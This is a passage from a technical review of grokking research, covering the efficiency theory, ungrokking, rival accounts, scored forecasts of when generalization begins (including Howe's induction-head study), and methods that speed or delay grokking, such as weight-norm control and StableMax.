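In this theory, efficiency matters because of weight decay, so the most serious objection is that grokking sometimes happens without it. Varma and colleagues call this the biggest limitation of their explanation, but they consider the explanation incomplete rather than wrong. They suggest that gradient descent itself favors low-norm solutions to some extent, which adds to the effect of weight decay. That would explain why grokking gets slower, but doesn't always disappear, as weight decay goes to zero. The suggestion is reasonable, but they made it after the fact and did not test it.

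Later results are mixed. *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026) reports that networks learning several tasks took roughly 28,000 to 45,000 steps to grok at moderate weight decay and about 98,000 or more at low weight decay, and did not grok without it. But *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (Gning and Dohmatob, 2026) proves that a simple model can grok without weight decay. The model's inputs contain one weak feature that always reveals the label and many noise features unrelated to the label. The model quickly fits the training labels using the noise and only slowly learns the weak feature.

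This model also has a minimum dataset size, but for a reason that doesn't involve comparing the norms of two circuits. When there are more noise features than examples, the noise alone can fit every training label. No error is left to strengthen the real feature, so test accuracy ends at chance.

The cancellation of weight decay can also fail in this model, because the penalty on the real feature grows in proportion to its output, while the penalty on the noise weights grows with the square of their output. The number of examples needed therefore rises with weight decay. With 400 examples, 360 noise features and a very weak signal, the model grokked at zero or slight weight decay, but at a weight decay of 0.001 it never reached the target of 95% test accuracy. Varma and colleagues' prediction about weight decay held in the networks they tested, but it therefore needn't hold for every pair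 of memorizing and generalizing solutions.

*Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (Prakash and Martin, 2026) reports a different kind of late failure. Prakash and Martin trained a network on handwritten digits without weight decay for about ten million steps. Its test accuracy peaked at around one million steps and then fell to about 50%, although the training data never changed and training accuracy stayed perfect. A network trained on modular addition also collapsed. Prakash and Martin note that the efficiency theory assumes weight decay and so does not predict this. Adding weight decay to the digit network made the collapse smaller, which fits the idea that weight decay protects generalizing solutions. Still, some networks evidently stop generalizing for reasons other than too little data.

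The most direct test is to find a network that groks without weight decay, continue training it on smaller and smaller subsets of its training data, and see whether it ungroks at a sharp threshold. On AXRP, Varma agreed that the theory predicts this, as long as some other form of efficiency replaces weight norm. Prakash and Martin's experiment doesn't settle whether this happens because they never reduced the dataset.

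### Generalization below the critical size

Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025), in *When Data Falls Short*, report grokking below the critical size. They trained a teacher network to grok addition and subtraction modulo 113, then trained a student network on the same operations modulo 107 using *distillation*, in which the student learns to match the teacher's output probabilities as well as the correct answers. With 20% of the table, a network trained without distillation did not generalize within 30,000 steps. The distilled student generalized quickly, even without weight decay and while its weight norm rose.

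The two groups mean different things by the critical size, so this may not be a refutation. Singh and colleagues put it at 25% of the table because their networks did not grok with that amount or less. Twenty percent of a table modulo 107 is about 2,290 examples, yet Varma and colleagues saw many runs generalize fully with 1,500 to 2,050 examples of a slightly larger table, after millions of passes. Singh and colleagues' networks may therefore have had more data than the critical size but too little training.

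Even a clear success below the threshold would be consistent with the efficiency argument. A teacher's output gives a probability for every possible answer, so there is much more to memorize per example, and the teacher has already learned the general rule. Distillation should therefore make memorizing less efficient and the general rule easier to find. The result does show that the critical size depends on the training signal as well as the task, so that size can't serve as a fixed minimum for how much data a network needs.

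### Replications and rival accounts

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*, repeated the experiments on addition modulo 113 with networks of different widths and 11 seeds per setting. Wider networks needed less data, reaching near-perfect accuracy with about 3,000 examples at width 64, compared with 4,000 at width 32. Huang and colleagues report semi-grokking over a range of about 1,000 examples, far more than one would expect from six runs in 200. But their main results are averages over seeds, and an average of 50% could come from half the runs grokking and half failing, though they also show one run that settled at a middling accuracy. They use "ungrokking" differently, for networks that memorize from the start and never generalize, so their study does not replicate the original ungrokking effect.

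Huang and colleagues also drew a new prediction from the two-circuit account. Larger networks can memorize more, but they have a lower critical size. On a small dataset, test accuracy should therefore rise with network size, fall once the network can memorize everything, and rise again once the critical size drops below the size of the dataset. Researchers already knew this pattern as *double descent*. Huang and colleagues predicted that it would appear with little data and become clearer on a harder task, and both predictions held in their experiments.

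Semi-grokking looks rarer in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (Ootani, 2026), which studies a transformer with only 11,856 weights. On tasks such as a·b + c·d modulo 10, most runs ended near chance or near perfect accuracy, with a sharp threshold between the two. The network did not arrange its numbers on the circle that the trigonometric algorithm uses, which is further evidence that a threshold doesn't depend on that algorithm.

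Ootani found that, with the amount of data fixed, raising weight decay increased the share of runs that grokked from 20% to 90%, but very strong weight decay reduced it to zero. Each run lasted at most 1,500 passes, so weight decay may have changed the speed of grokking rather than the data threshold. Even so, an engineer with a limited budget would see the data requirement change with weight decay. Ootani also found that changing the number of processor threads, which only alters rounding errors, changed the outcome of 49 out of 300 runs but had no detectable effect on the overall rate of grokking. Single runs near a threshold, including individual examples of semi-grokking, are therefore poor evidence.

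The strongest rival account is Tian's (2025) *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*, which analyzes the direction of training steps in a two-layer network. Tian shows that, early in training, each neuron climbs a landscape whose peaks are the features it can learn. The peaks correspond to general features, such as the waves of the trigonometric algorithm, when there is enough data, but can become memorized answers when there is too little. For addition modulo M, Tian proves that a number of examples proportional to M log M is enough to preserve the general peaks. The full table has M² entries, so the required fraction shrinks as M grows, by a factor of about 3.6 between M = 23 and M = 127. In experiments with 20 seeds per setting, the boundary between memorizing and generalizing followed this curve closely.

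Unlike the efficiency theory, Tian's account gives a formula for how the threshold changes with the task. The learning rate also matters in Tian's account. With 20% of the table for M = 127, networks found the general solution at learning rates of 0.001 and 0.002 but memorized at 0.005. The efficiency theory doesn't predict this difference because it compares only the circuits' final efficiency. Tian's formula also contains no weight decay, so the overlapping curves in the ungrokking experiment don't favor one account over the other. But Tian explained ungrokking and semi-grokking two years after Varma and colleagues had found them.

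Sharp thresholds can also arise without any comparison of weight norms. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) ranks solutions by a measure of how many nearby weight settings work almost equally well. In this statistical framework, the favored solution can switch abruptly at a certain number of examples, but the framework does not predict when a network in training will make the switch. Weight-norm accounts also have some support. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) found that the norm at which networks grok barely changes with the amount of training data but does change with weight decay. The efficiency theory would also lead us to expect a constant norm for a generalizing circuit, so this finding does not favor either side.

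### Grading the predictions

| Prediction | Relation to the theory | Result | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only memorizing gets less efficient with more data | Entailed | Confirmed on modular addition | B |
| Ungrokking at a sharp threshold | Entailed, but not its position | Confirmed on modular addition and many other tasks | B |
| Weight decay does not move the threshold | Entailed if both norms grow alike | Confirmed on most tasks | B |
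| Semi-grokking | Allowed | At least 6 of 200 runs | C |

The prediction about weight decay comes closest to an A. Power and colleagues had found that weight decay more than halved the data a network needed, so extrapolating from their results would suggest that it affects ungrokking too. The theory correctly implied that it would have no effect. But nobody compared the two forecasts formally, and someone with no theory might also guess "no effect". A simple rule of thumb predicts ungrokking itself fairly well: if a network can't learn a task from 1,000 examples, it probably won't keep the skill when trained further on only 1,000. Semi-grokking gets a C because the theory implied only that it was possible, although the theory did lead Varma and colleagues to look for it.

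An A would require a numerical prediction. One could get it from the efficiency measurements by training a few memorizing networks and a few generalizing networks on a new task, plotting their norms against dataset size, and finding where the curves cross. The method would pass if the crossing point predicted the point of ungrokking better than a curve drawn through a few ordinary training runs. On AXRP, Varma proposed using these measurements in a similar way, to predict the gap between training and test performance at any dataset size.

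## Forecasting when generalization will begin

The efficiency theory describes where a network ends up but not when it gets there. One of Varma and colleagues' networks took ten million passes through its data. Deciding whether to continue a run requires a signal that can be measured during training, and researchers have proposed many since 2023. The usual evidence for a signal is a plot in which it changes before test accuracy does. This is weak evidence, because a signal that changed at step 1,000 of every run would also precede the rise in test accuracy whenever that rise came later.

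### Rules for scoring a forecast

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, gives a set of rules that would expose such a signal. In outline:

1. Define the event as a fixed level of performance that lasts for more than one check.
2. Choose a signal that uses only the run so far.
3. Set the alarm threshold on one group of runs and score it on another.
4. Include runs in which the event cannot happen.
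5. Report the *lead time*, which is the number of steps from alarm to event, together with the *false alarm* rate, which is the share of eventless runs that raised an alarm.
6. Race the signal against the loss curve, giving the loss the best threshold that anyone could have picked for it.
7. Freeze every number, train new networks and score them once.

A signal's measured lead time can depend heavily on how the start of generalization is defined. Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, trained small transformers to report how deeply nested each bracket in a string is. For one random seed, the signal appeared at step 200. The network reached 95% test accuracy at step 600 but did not hold 98% for three checks in a row until step 2,900. The lead is therefore 400 steps by the first definition and 2,700 by the second. Howe at first defined the event as half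 of each run's own maximum, but had to abandon this definition after outliers made it fail twice.

If a run ends without generalizing but would have done so with more training, an alarm on that run is correct. False alarms are therefore better measured on networks that have settled on a wrong solution or that the researcher has deliberately prevented from learning the skill, for example by removing the training examples that teach it. Howe allows false alarms in at most 5% of runs that end without generalizing and requires at least five such runs in each group, having once fitted a threshold to a single such run and found the resulting rule useless.

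Lead time has to accompany any measure of how well a signal ranks runs by when they begin to generalize. A signal that appears only when generalization begins ranks the runs perfectly but gives no advance warning.

### Restricted and excluded loss

Nanda and colleagues used the deletions that had confirmed the trigonometric algorithm to define two progress measures, which they computed throughout training. *Restricted loss* is the loss when only a constant and the key frequencies remain in the logits. *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training examples when the key frequencies are deleted from the logits. Memorized answers should be spread over all the frequencies, so this deletion should raise the loss much less in a network that has only memorized than in one that adds with cosines.

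While the circuit was forming, ordinary training and test loss stayed flat, but excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall. Both changes began thousands of passes before test loss suddenly dropped, so the two measures showed progress early, as intended.

Nobody could have computed either measure during training, because both require the key frequencies of the finished network. Nanda and colleagues also tracked a measure that doesn't require them, the Gini coefficient, which here shows how unevenly the weights are spread over all frequencies. But it rose sharply only while test loss was already falling. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they have no notion of a critical value that would let them predict when the transition will happen.

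One possible fix is to predict the winning frequencies early. A proof by He and colleagues about competing frequencies in a simplified network suggests that the starting weights contain the information needed to do this. Using restricted loss to forecast during training would still require a threshold and a set of runs in which generalization never begins. The two measures are mediocre forecasts of timing because they explain the delay after the fact.

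### Signals that need no circuit

Other researchers looked for quantities that can be computed during training without identifying the network's circuit. Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023) used the training loss in *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*. They trained two-layer transformers on addition modulo 97 over a grid of learning rates and weight decays. For each combination, they measured how strongly the loss oscillated in the first 400 steps and compared this with validation accuracy at step 10,000. Maps of the two quantities across the grid look alike, which suggests that the first 4% of a run may help predict whether the network will generalize.

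The oscillations don't indicate when grokking will begin. Notsawo and colleagues also did not set a threshold for predicting grokking or count false alarms, and they note that a large learning rate can strengthen the oscillations without causing grokking. To predict timing, they used a simpler method, a power law fitted to earlier runs that relates the delay before grokking to the share of the data in the training set. They stopped a run once it had gone 1,000 steps past the predicted point. This kind of curve is a reasonable baseline for evaluating any later signal.

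Xu's signal, the *commutator defect*, measures whether the order of two training steps matters. Take two small batches of training examples, A and B. Starting from the same weights, train on A and then B, and separately on B and then A. The defect is

D = ‖θ_AB − θ_BA‖ / (‖step on A‖ · ‖step on B‖)

where θ_AB and θ_BA are the two sets of final weights. If the slope of the loss is the same everywhere nearby, the order makes no difference and D is zero. A large D means that the loss surface is strongly curved. Xu's alarm goes off when the defect exceeds both ten times its starting level and an absolute floor of 20.

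Xu tested the alarm on the bracket task and on SCAN, in which a network translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. On SCAN, 12 of 13 runs grokked. The alarm preceded grokking by 800 to 112,000 steps in 11 of them and never went off in the twelfth. On the bracket task, the alarm's lead time ranged from 200 to 65,000 steps.

*ILDR* (Golwala, 2026) instead measures the network's internal representations, using the inter/intra-class distance ratio (ILDR). Golwala groups held-out examples by their correct answer and compares their vectors from the second-to-last layer. The ratio is the average squared distance between group centers divided by the average squared spread within a group, so it grows as the groups tighten and move apart. Golwala predicts generalization once the ratio reaches 2.5 times its value at step 3,000. In eight runs of multiplication modulo 97, the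 ratio reached this threshold 500 to 1,300 steps before held-out accuracy passed 95%, and 950 steps before on average. A drop in weight norm, Golwala's baseline, came 450 steps too late on average.

The lead depends on how slow the grokking is. In single runs, ILDR signaled grokking 3,400 steps early with 20% of the data, 500 steps late with 40%, and with no lead at 50%. Its most impressive lead was 14,800 steps, on a table of permutations, but the baseline, weight norm, gave 12,600 steps of warning in the same run. A more basic problem is that ILDR uses the correct answers to held-out examples. Anyone who has those can also plot the held-out loss, which may start to move before accuracy does. Golwala did not compare ILDR with held-out loss.

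### From a warning to a date

An alarm is more useful if it comes with a date. Xu fitted a formula to the 11 SCAN runs:

lead = 0.149 × (grokking time)^1.18

The fit looks excellent, with an R² of 0.990, which means the power law accounts for 99% of the variation on a logarithmic scale. Xu suggests that generalization is likely to follow an alarm within a window that such a law can predict.

The formula does not work as a forecast because it needs the grokking time, which is unknown in advance, as its input. It also gives impossible leads for slow runs. For Xu's slowest run, which grokked at step 115,000, it gives a lead of about 139,600 steps, which would put the warning 24,600 steps before training began. The lead exceeds the grokking time in any run that groks after about 39,000 steps. Xu's formula for the bracket task has the same problem with its slowest run, giving a lead of 70,600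 steps when the run grokked at step 68,000.

Solving the formula for the grokking time doesn't give a reliable forecast. For an alarm at step 1,000, it gives two solutions, about step 2,600 and about step 33,000. The formula has no solution for alarms after about step 2,400, yet the alarm in the slowest run came at step 3,000. The raw data are also ambiguous, with alarms at step 1,000 preceding grokking at steps 1,800, 7,200 and 14,500 at three different learning rates.

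The R² is so high because the alarm always comes early. On SCAN, it came between steps 700 and 3,000, while grokking times ranged from 1,700 to 115,000 steps. The lead is the grokking time minus the alarm time, which is fairly small, so the lead necessarily tracks the grokking time closely. Almost any event in early training would produce a similar fit.

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, fitted a power law that predicts the time left before grokking from the current *spectral entropy* of the second-to-last layer. This entropy is 1 when the layer's activity varies equally in all directions and 0 when it varies in only one. In all ten runs, it fell below about 0.61 before grokking, on average 1,020 steps ahead. The forecasts came 12,370 steps before grokking on average, with a 95% interval of 6,000 steps either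 way. This is a real forecast, though a vague one, because the full interval is nearly as long as the average warning.

### False alarms

None of these leads means much without a count of false alarms. Xu reports no false positives in six control runs without weight decay, but this shows only that none of the six grokked, not whether the alarm went off in them. It may have gone off, because it requires only a tenfold rise in curvature above the starting level, and Xu notes that curvature grew 30- to 50-fold in earlier arithmetic runs that did not grok. Golwala did not measure a false alarm rate, and every run with unmodified training grokked. Truong and colleagues found a false alarm in a different design, a plain network without attention, whose entropy collapsed although it never grokked. They conclude that the collapse is necessary but not sufficient for grokking.

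In *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026) recorded the log-probability that the network gave to the correct answer on each of 100 fixed training examples. They did this at each training step and summarized the values by 19 quantiles. Over a short window of training, they fitted a linear rule for how the quantiles change from step to step. The *residual* is the relative error of that rule. A large residual means that the network's outputs are changing in a way that the linear rule doesn't capture.

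They scored the alarm on new random seeds for addition, with 5 runs that grokked and 12 that did not.

| Alarm rule | Grokking runs caught | False alarms | Median lead in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual above 5 times its baseline, once | 5 of 5 | 11 of 12 | 1,774 |
| Above 10 times, in two windows in a row | 4 of 5 | 6 of 12 | 1,068 |
| Above 20 times, once | 2 of 5 | 3 of 12 | Not given |

Someone who acted on the middle rule would have been wrong six times out of ten. The 95% confidence interval for its median lead is 142 to 2,426 steps. On another group of seeds, the rule detected none of the grokking runs.

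Wang and colleagues compared the residual with weight norm, scoring each run by the highest value each signal reached. A grokking run outscored a non-grokking run in 98% of comparisons using weight norm, but in only 41% using the residual, which is worse than chance. When they set the thresholds to give both signals the same false alarm rate, however, the residual detected 75% of grokking runs, with a median lead of about 270 steps, while weight norm detected none. The residual therefore has some value for predicting when a run will grok, although weight norm is better for predicting whether it will.

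Two of these studies also let the alarm trigger a change in training. When Golwala's alarm went off, multiplying the learning rate by five lowered the average grokking step over three seeds from 5,567 to 4,900, and tripling weight decay lowered it to 5,000. Cutting weight decay to a tenth raised it to 16,267, and cutting the learning rate to a tenth prevented grokking in two of the three runs. Golwala takes this as a sign that ILDR tracks a condition for generalization. However, Golwala did not test the same changes at other times, so the experiment mostly confirms that learning rate and weight decay affect grokking. The speedups are also within the noise, since an unmodified run with seed 42 grokked at step 5,000 in one experiment and at step 6,400 in another on the same task.

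Wang and colleagues halved the learning rate when their alarm went off, and in control runs they halved it at fixed or random times. The alarm gave no reliable speedup, and a tenth of the runs that used it failed, while none of the others did.

### What happens when the training recipe changes

Howe's study applies all seven rules, and it began with grokking. It used 466 existing runs of networks trained on modular arithmetic or, in the style of *Omnigrok*, on handwritten digits. In some runs, changes to the training altered the time of generalization by a factor of up to about 100. A forecaster that combined several measurements was tested on held-out runs of the same kind as those used to build it. It gave a median warning of 10,400 steps, or 60% of the delay, and raised no false alarms in runs stuck on a wrong solution.

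The forecaster then failed on digit networks with modified training. Howe had fitted it to ordinary runs, in which the weight norm is a good indicator of when generalization will begin, but some of the modifications held the norm at levels where ordinary runs never generalize. Forecasts from the norm alone dropped to a median lead time of zero. The combined forecaster failed too, because the modifications disturbed the measurements that had limited its false alarms. A simpler probe of the network's representations still gave 4,400 to 16,400 steps of warning, but was prone to false alarms in runs that only looked promising.

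To address this, Howe combined the probe with a range of weight norms in which generalization is possible. The range came from earlier work on how weight norm sets the delay, rather than from fitting to the runs. The combined method still gave 12,400 steps of warning under the modified training and missed no events. It relied on an account of training dynamics and did not require knowing the network's algorithm.

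Forecasting worked less well on arithmetic. In one set of Howe's arithmetic runs, the right structure was complete but something still blocked generalization. No forecaster could stay within the 5% limit on these runs, because they showed more signs of progress than successful runs did before generalizing. Another probe, which needed no labels, seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning, but it raised false alarms on new blocked runs and failed a confirmation test that Howe had registered in advance. It was mainly detecting that the training had changed.

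### A circuit with a known first part

For language models, Howe used a circuit whose parts have to form in order. If "Ada Lovelace" appears early in a text and "Ada" appears again later, a model can predict "Lovelace" by looking back to the first "Ada" and copying what followed. Transformers usually implement this ability, called *induction*, with two *attention heads*, components that move information between positions in the text. An early head, the *previous-token head*, attaches to each word a record of the word before it, so "Lovelace" carries the record "after Ada". At the second "Ada", a later head, the *induction head*, searches for that record and copies the word that carries it. The later head has nothing to search for until the early one works, so the previous-token head should form first, and its appearance should signal that the copying ability will follow.

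There is already a good baseline that looks at no internals at all. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained language models with many combinations of batch size B (the number of text sequences per update) and context size C (the length of each sequence in tokens). The number of updates before induction heads appear follows

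updates = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens per update, this comes to about 2,800 updates. Model size made no significant difference. Predicted and observed times, measured in training tokens, had a correlation of 0.986. The forecast can be made before training starts, but it predicts the same time for every run with the same settings.

Howe therefore trained 30 two-layer transformers, with identical settings but different random seeds, on an artificial language in which each token depends on the one before it and some stretches of text repeat. The event was a gain of two nats from repetition at two consecutive checks. A gain of two nats means that the model gives the right token about seven times as much probability. The event occurred between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The alarm went off when the score of the previous-token head passed 0.10.

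| Signal | Rank correlation with the event | Median lead in steps |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token head | 0.977 | 975 |
| Training loss, with the best threshold chosen in hindsight | 0.977 | 50 |
| Early, gradual rise in copying ability | −0.03 | Not given |

The loss curve and the circuit do equally well at ranking. Howe had registered ranking as the measure of success, so this comparison failed by the study's own rules. However, the circuit provides a warning about 15% of the run before generalization begins, while the loss crosses its threshold only when generalization is practically under way.

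To measure false alarms, Howe trained 15 more networks that could not learn induction. Ten saw the same language without repetition, and five had only one layer, too few for the two-step circuit. The method raised no false alarms on any of the 15. Howe had expected the previous-token head to form in the first ten anyway and cause false alarms, so this registered prediction also failed, although the method did better than predicted.

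### Blind tests and the trap language

Howe used the first 15 seeds to set a forecast band of 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm. For each blind test, Howe posted the frozen rule in a public, time-stamped record before training the new networks. The rule for the last test multiplied the time of the alarm instead of adding a fixed number of steps.

| Test | What changed | Events inside the band | False alarms |
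|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out seeds (not blind) | Nothing | 15 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Blind test 1 | Wider network, less repetition | 10 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
| Blind test 2 | New artificial language | 9 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
| Blind test 3, multiplying rule | New learning rate | 5 of 5 | 0 |

Howe also tried to make the method fail. In the simple language, a previous-token head is useful only for induction. In a new "trap" language, the next token also depended on the token before the current one, so the head was useful even without induction. Howe predicted that the method would give false alarms for networks that could not learn induction, and it did for all ten.

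The fix was to require both a previous-token head and some early sign of copying at the same check. Neither was reliable alone, because in the trap language the head was misleading and the copying signal briefly gave false alarms in two of ten normal runs. Together they gave no false alarms in either language. In the trap language, the combined signal ranked ten runs perfectly, with a median lead of 1,900 steps. This result suggests being cautious about monitoring a single component, because a network can build the first part of a circuit for some other purpose. Only an understanding of the whole circuit suggests what else to check for.

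### One forecast, worked through

Another failure led to the multiplying rule. To find out what sets the gap between alarm and event, Howe halved the learning rate in one experiment and the batch size in another. Each change made the gap about 2.3 times as long, so a fixed number of steps cannot be right in general. Looking back over 80 runs, Howe found that the alarm came at a nearly constant fraction of the way to the event, with a median of 0.843. The rule therefore multiplies the step of the alarm by about 1.19 to predict the event, with a band from 1.11 to 1.36. The alarm was the previous-token head in most of these runs and the combined signal in the trap language.

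Suppose the alarm goes off at step 5,000. The forecast is 1.19 × 5,000 = 5,950, and the band runs from 1.11 × 5,000 = 5,550 to 1.36 × 5,000 = 6,800. The older rule would give a much narrower band, from 5,825 to 6,125, but it is safe only if the learning rate and batch size match those of the runs used to set it.

The 30 runs with identical settings all had their events within a window of 1,750 steps, so someone who had seen them could have predicted that window for the next run before it started, without measuring anything. The wider band, at 1,250 steps, is only a modest improvement on this, while the tighter band is a clear improvement. The third blind test was also rather easy, because the events came at 1.160 to 1.226 times the alarm step and the band was almost four times as wide as that range. The wide band's advantage is that it still applies after a change that would have invalidated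 both the tight band and the window from earlier runs.

### How much credit the circuit deserves

Howe's forecasts have the strongest case for an A of any discussed so far. Howe publicly committed to them before the data existed, and they follow from the order in which the parts of a known circuit must form. They also gave about 20 times as much warning as the best loss threshold. This comparison comes from the first 30 runs rather than the blind tests, which is a small weakness.

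A larger limitation is that this is a single-author study of one ability in small models, run on one consumer graphics card, and no independent replication seems to have appeared. The public record of its predictions is the author's own, not a third party's. There would be little to forecast if results did not vary between seeds, and that variation exceeded the registered minimum ratio of 1.3 by only 0.01.

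Results from larger models offer partial support. Howe examined checkpoints (copies saved during training) of seven public language models in three families, including five Pythia models with 70 to 410 million weights. The previous-token head appeared before the copying ability in all three families. One OLMo-2 model had the head after a billion tokens of training but could not yet copy. All five Pythia models first showed the ability at the same checkpoint, after about 2.1 billion tokens, as the formula of Aoyama and colleagues would suggest for models with the same batch and context size. With one run per setting and long gaps between checkpoints, such records can confirm the order of events but can't test a forecast for an individual run.

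The loss curve ranked the runs equally well, so knowing the mechanism did not improve the ranking. It did give earlier warning, and some robustness when training conditions changed, because knowing why a signal should precede the event helped Howe choose what to combine it with. Both benefits require a known precursor. Howe points out that most of the abilities that worry AI developers have no known precursor, and that a company training one very large model has no set of blocked runs on which to count false alarms.

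## Speeding up, delaying and blocking grokking

Golwala changed the learning rate mainly to test an alarm. Other researchers have tried to change when a network generalizes, and they report speedups from none to fiftyfold. A speedup is the training time of an unmodified run divided by that of a modified one, so a slow unmodified run can make almost any method look good. Claims that a method blocks grokking need similar care, because they usually mean only that the network had not generalized when the experiment stopped. Most of the methods act on the weights or on the *gradient*, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Each training step moves the weights against the gradient. Ungrokking is an exception, because it reverses generalization by removing training examples.

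### Starting large and staying small

The *Omnigrok* team traced the delay to weights that start out too large. When they plotted loss against weight norm, training loss fell and then stayed near zero, like an L, while test loss fell and rose again, like a U. If weight decay of strength γ does all the work of shrinking the weights, their norm falls in proportion to e^(−γt), and the wait is roughly

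t ≈ ln(w₀ / w_c) / γ

where w₀ is the starting norm and w_c is the norm at which networks generalize. Doubling weight decay should halve the wait. Starting six times too large instead of three times should lengthen it by only about 60%. The team checked the first of these in a small network trained to imitate another one. The time to generalize was inversely proportional to weight decay, and the time to fit the training set did not change. This is a prediction about the size of an effect, which the two-circuit account does not offer. It gets a B, credited to the training-dynamics account, because nobody compared it with a curve drawn through a few earlier runs.

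The same idea let the team produce grokking where it does not normally occur. When they trained on 1,000 handwritten digits instead of 60,000 and enlarged the starting weights, test accuracy rose long after the network had fitted the training digits. With 1,000 film reviews and starting weights six times the usual size, a network fitted its training set within about 100 steps and began to generalize at around step 1,000. With 200 molecules and starting weights three times the usual size, test loss dropped sharply at around step 10,000. The delay did not appear with ordinary starting weights. Enlarging the weights also does not produce grokking when there are plenty of reviews or molecules, because the training and test curves then have nearly the same shape.

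Networks trained on arithmetic start with an ordinary weight norm, but their weights grow while they memorize, so shrinking the starting weights was not enough to remove grokking. Holding the norm at a small value throughout training almost eliminated the delay.

### How much a held norm delays grokking

*The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* measures the effect of a held norm more precisely. Its researchers trained a two-layer network on addition modulo 59 and recorded the weight norm at which it generalized. They then trained copies with the same starting weights and data. From a point shortly after memorization, they rescaled all the weights after every step to keep the norm at ρ times the recorded value. The time to grok followed

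T ∝ e^(αρ), with α ≈ 7.5

Raising ρ from 1.0 to 1.1 therefore multiplies the time by e^0.75, or about 2.1. Over 16 seeds, the median time was 1,492 steps at ρ = 0.85, 4,077 at 1.00 and 13,426 at 1.15. The last two differ by a factor of 3.3, close to the 3.1 the law predicts. At ρ = 1.30 the median was 27,925 steps, well below the roughly 39,000 the law predicts, so growth slows at high norms.

The same researchers had earlier reported that a high norm prevents grokking. No run at ρ = 1.30 had grokked by step 20,000, but most of the runs generalized when the researchers allowed 30,000 steps.

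In a control that rescaled the weights to their usual norm after every step, there was almost no delay, so the rescaling itself is not responsible. Rescaling once and then training without further rescaling changed the time to grokking by no more than about 15%, because training soon brought the norm back. The norm also mattered much more than the learning rate. Varying the norm over the tested range changed the time by a factor of 19, while an eightfold change in learning rate changed it by a factor of 1.7 to 3.2.

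The law is more useful for delaying grokking than for speeding it up. Networks held below the usual norm grokked sooner, but no sooner than freely trained networks that reached the same norm through stronger weight decay, so tuning weight decay would give the same speedup. However, weight decay cannot reproduce the long delays that occur at high norms.

α also has to be measured again for each kind of network. In a one-layer network with attention it was 15.45, so the same 10% increase in norm multiplies the time by 4.7. That network had no *layer normalization*, a standard component of language models that rescales a network's internal activity to a fixed size. With layer normalization, the size of most weights hardly affects the output, and holding any one group of weights at a higher norm changed the grokking time by at most a factor of two.

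The law held only partly for sparse parity, the type of binary-digit task that Pearce and colleagues studied. The norm at grokking depended on the amount of data, and holding the norm high had the same effect as weakening weight decay. The researchers suggest that parity has many good solutions with different norms while modular addition has essentially one, but they did not test this.

### Grokking while the norm rises

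Other results, several of them described in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, suggest that the norm is not the underlying cause. Golechha saw grokking on digits and film reviews without weight decay, while the norm was rising. Minegishi and colleagues found that a sparse network generalized faster than a dense one of the same norm. Lyle and colleagues argue that the important quantity is the size of each update relative to the weights. The paper's reply is that the norm sets the pace only where it also sets the scale of the network's outputs. This is reasonable, but it makes output scale more basic than the norm.

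Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, also start from output scale. After memorization, the logits keep growing, which lowers the loss without changing any answers. They call this *naive loss minimization*. In many networks the easiest way to enlarge the logits is to enlarge the existing weights, so the training steps should come to point in the same direction as the weights. In the output layers, the cosine similarity between the steps and the weights reached 0.9, where 1 means the same direction.

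The growth eventually causes rounding errors in *softmax*, the standard formula for turning logits into probabilities, which adds up their exponentials. Suppose the correct logit is 17 higher than a wrong one. The wrong answer's term is then about 4 × 10⁻⁸ times the correct answer's, and adding 0.00000004 to 1 in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic gives exactly 1. When rounding has removed all the wrong terms, the computed loss is exactly zero and the example no longer pushes the correct logit up or down. Prieto and colleagues call this *softmax collapse*.

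They tested the mechanism directly. With medium-sized training sets and no weight decay, networks began to generalize, then stopped when the collapse set in. With 64-bit numbers, the collapse came later and test accuracy rose further. In another run, they removed the correct answer's part of the gradient while a network was partway through generalizing, and generalization stopped. This intervention comes close to meeting Woodward's standard because it interferes with the proposed cause and little else.

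Their first remedy, *StableMax*, replaces the exponential with a function that grows much more slowly:

s(x) = x + 1 if x ≥ 0, and s(x) = 1/(1 − x) if x < 0

The probability of an answer is its s(x) divided by the sum of s(x) over all answers. If the correct logit is 17 and the other 112 are 0, softmax gives the correct answer a probability of more than 99.999%. StableMax gives it 18/130, or 14%, so the network can still learn a lot from the example. When trained on 40% of the table for addition modulo 113 without weight decay, a network with softmax stayed at chance. With StableMax, it grokked and its weight norm rose substantially.

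A falling norm is therefore not necessary for grokking. The StableMax networks also concentrated their output weights on a few frequencies, as the trigonometric algorithm requires, so this pattern can probably form without weight decay clearing away memorized answers. Prieto and colleagues call this evidence superficial because they did not reverse-engineer the networks. *Label smoothing*, which trains a network to be slightly less than certain, also prevented the collapse but did not lead to full generalization.

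### Removing part of the gradient

The second remedy removes the part of each gradient that points along the weights. If w is the list of weights and g the gradient, the network trains on

g − (w·g / w·w) w

For example, if a network has only two weights, w = (3, 4), and the gradient is g = (2, 1), then w·g is 10 and w·w is 25. The method subtracts 10/25 × (3, 4) = (1.2, 1.6) from the gradient, which leaves (0.8, −0.6). This remainder is perpendicular to the weights, so a small step along it turns the weight vector without noticeably lengthening it.

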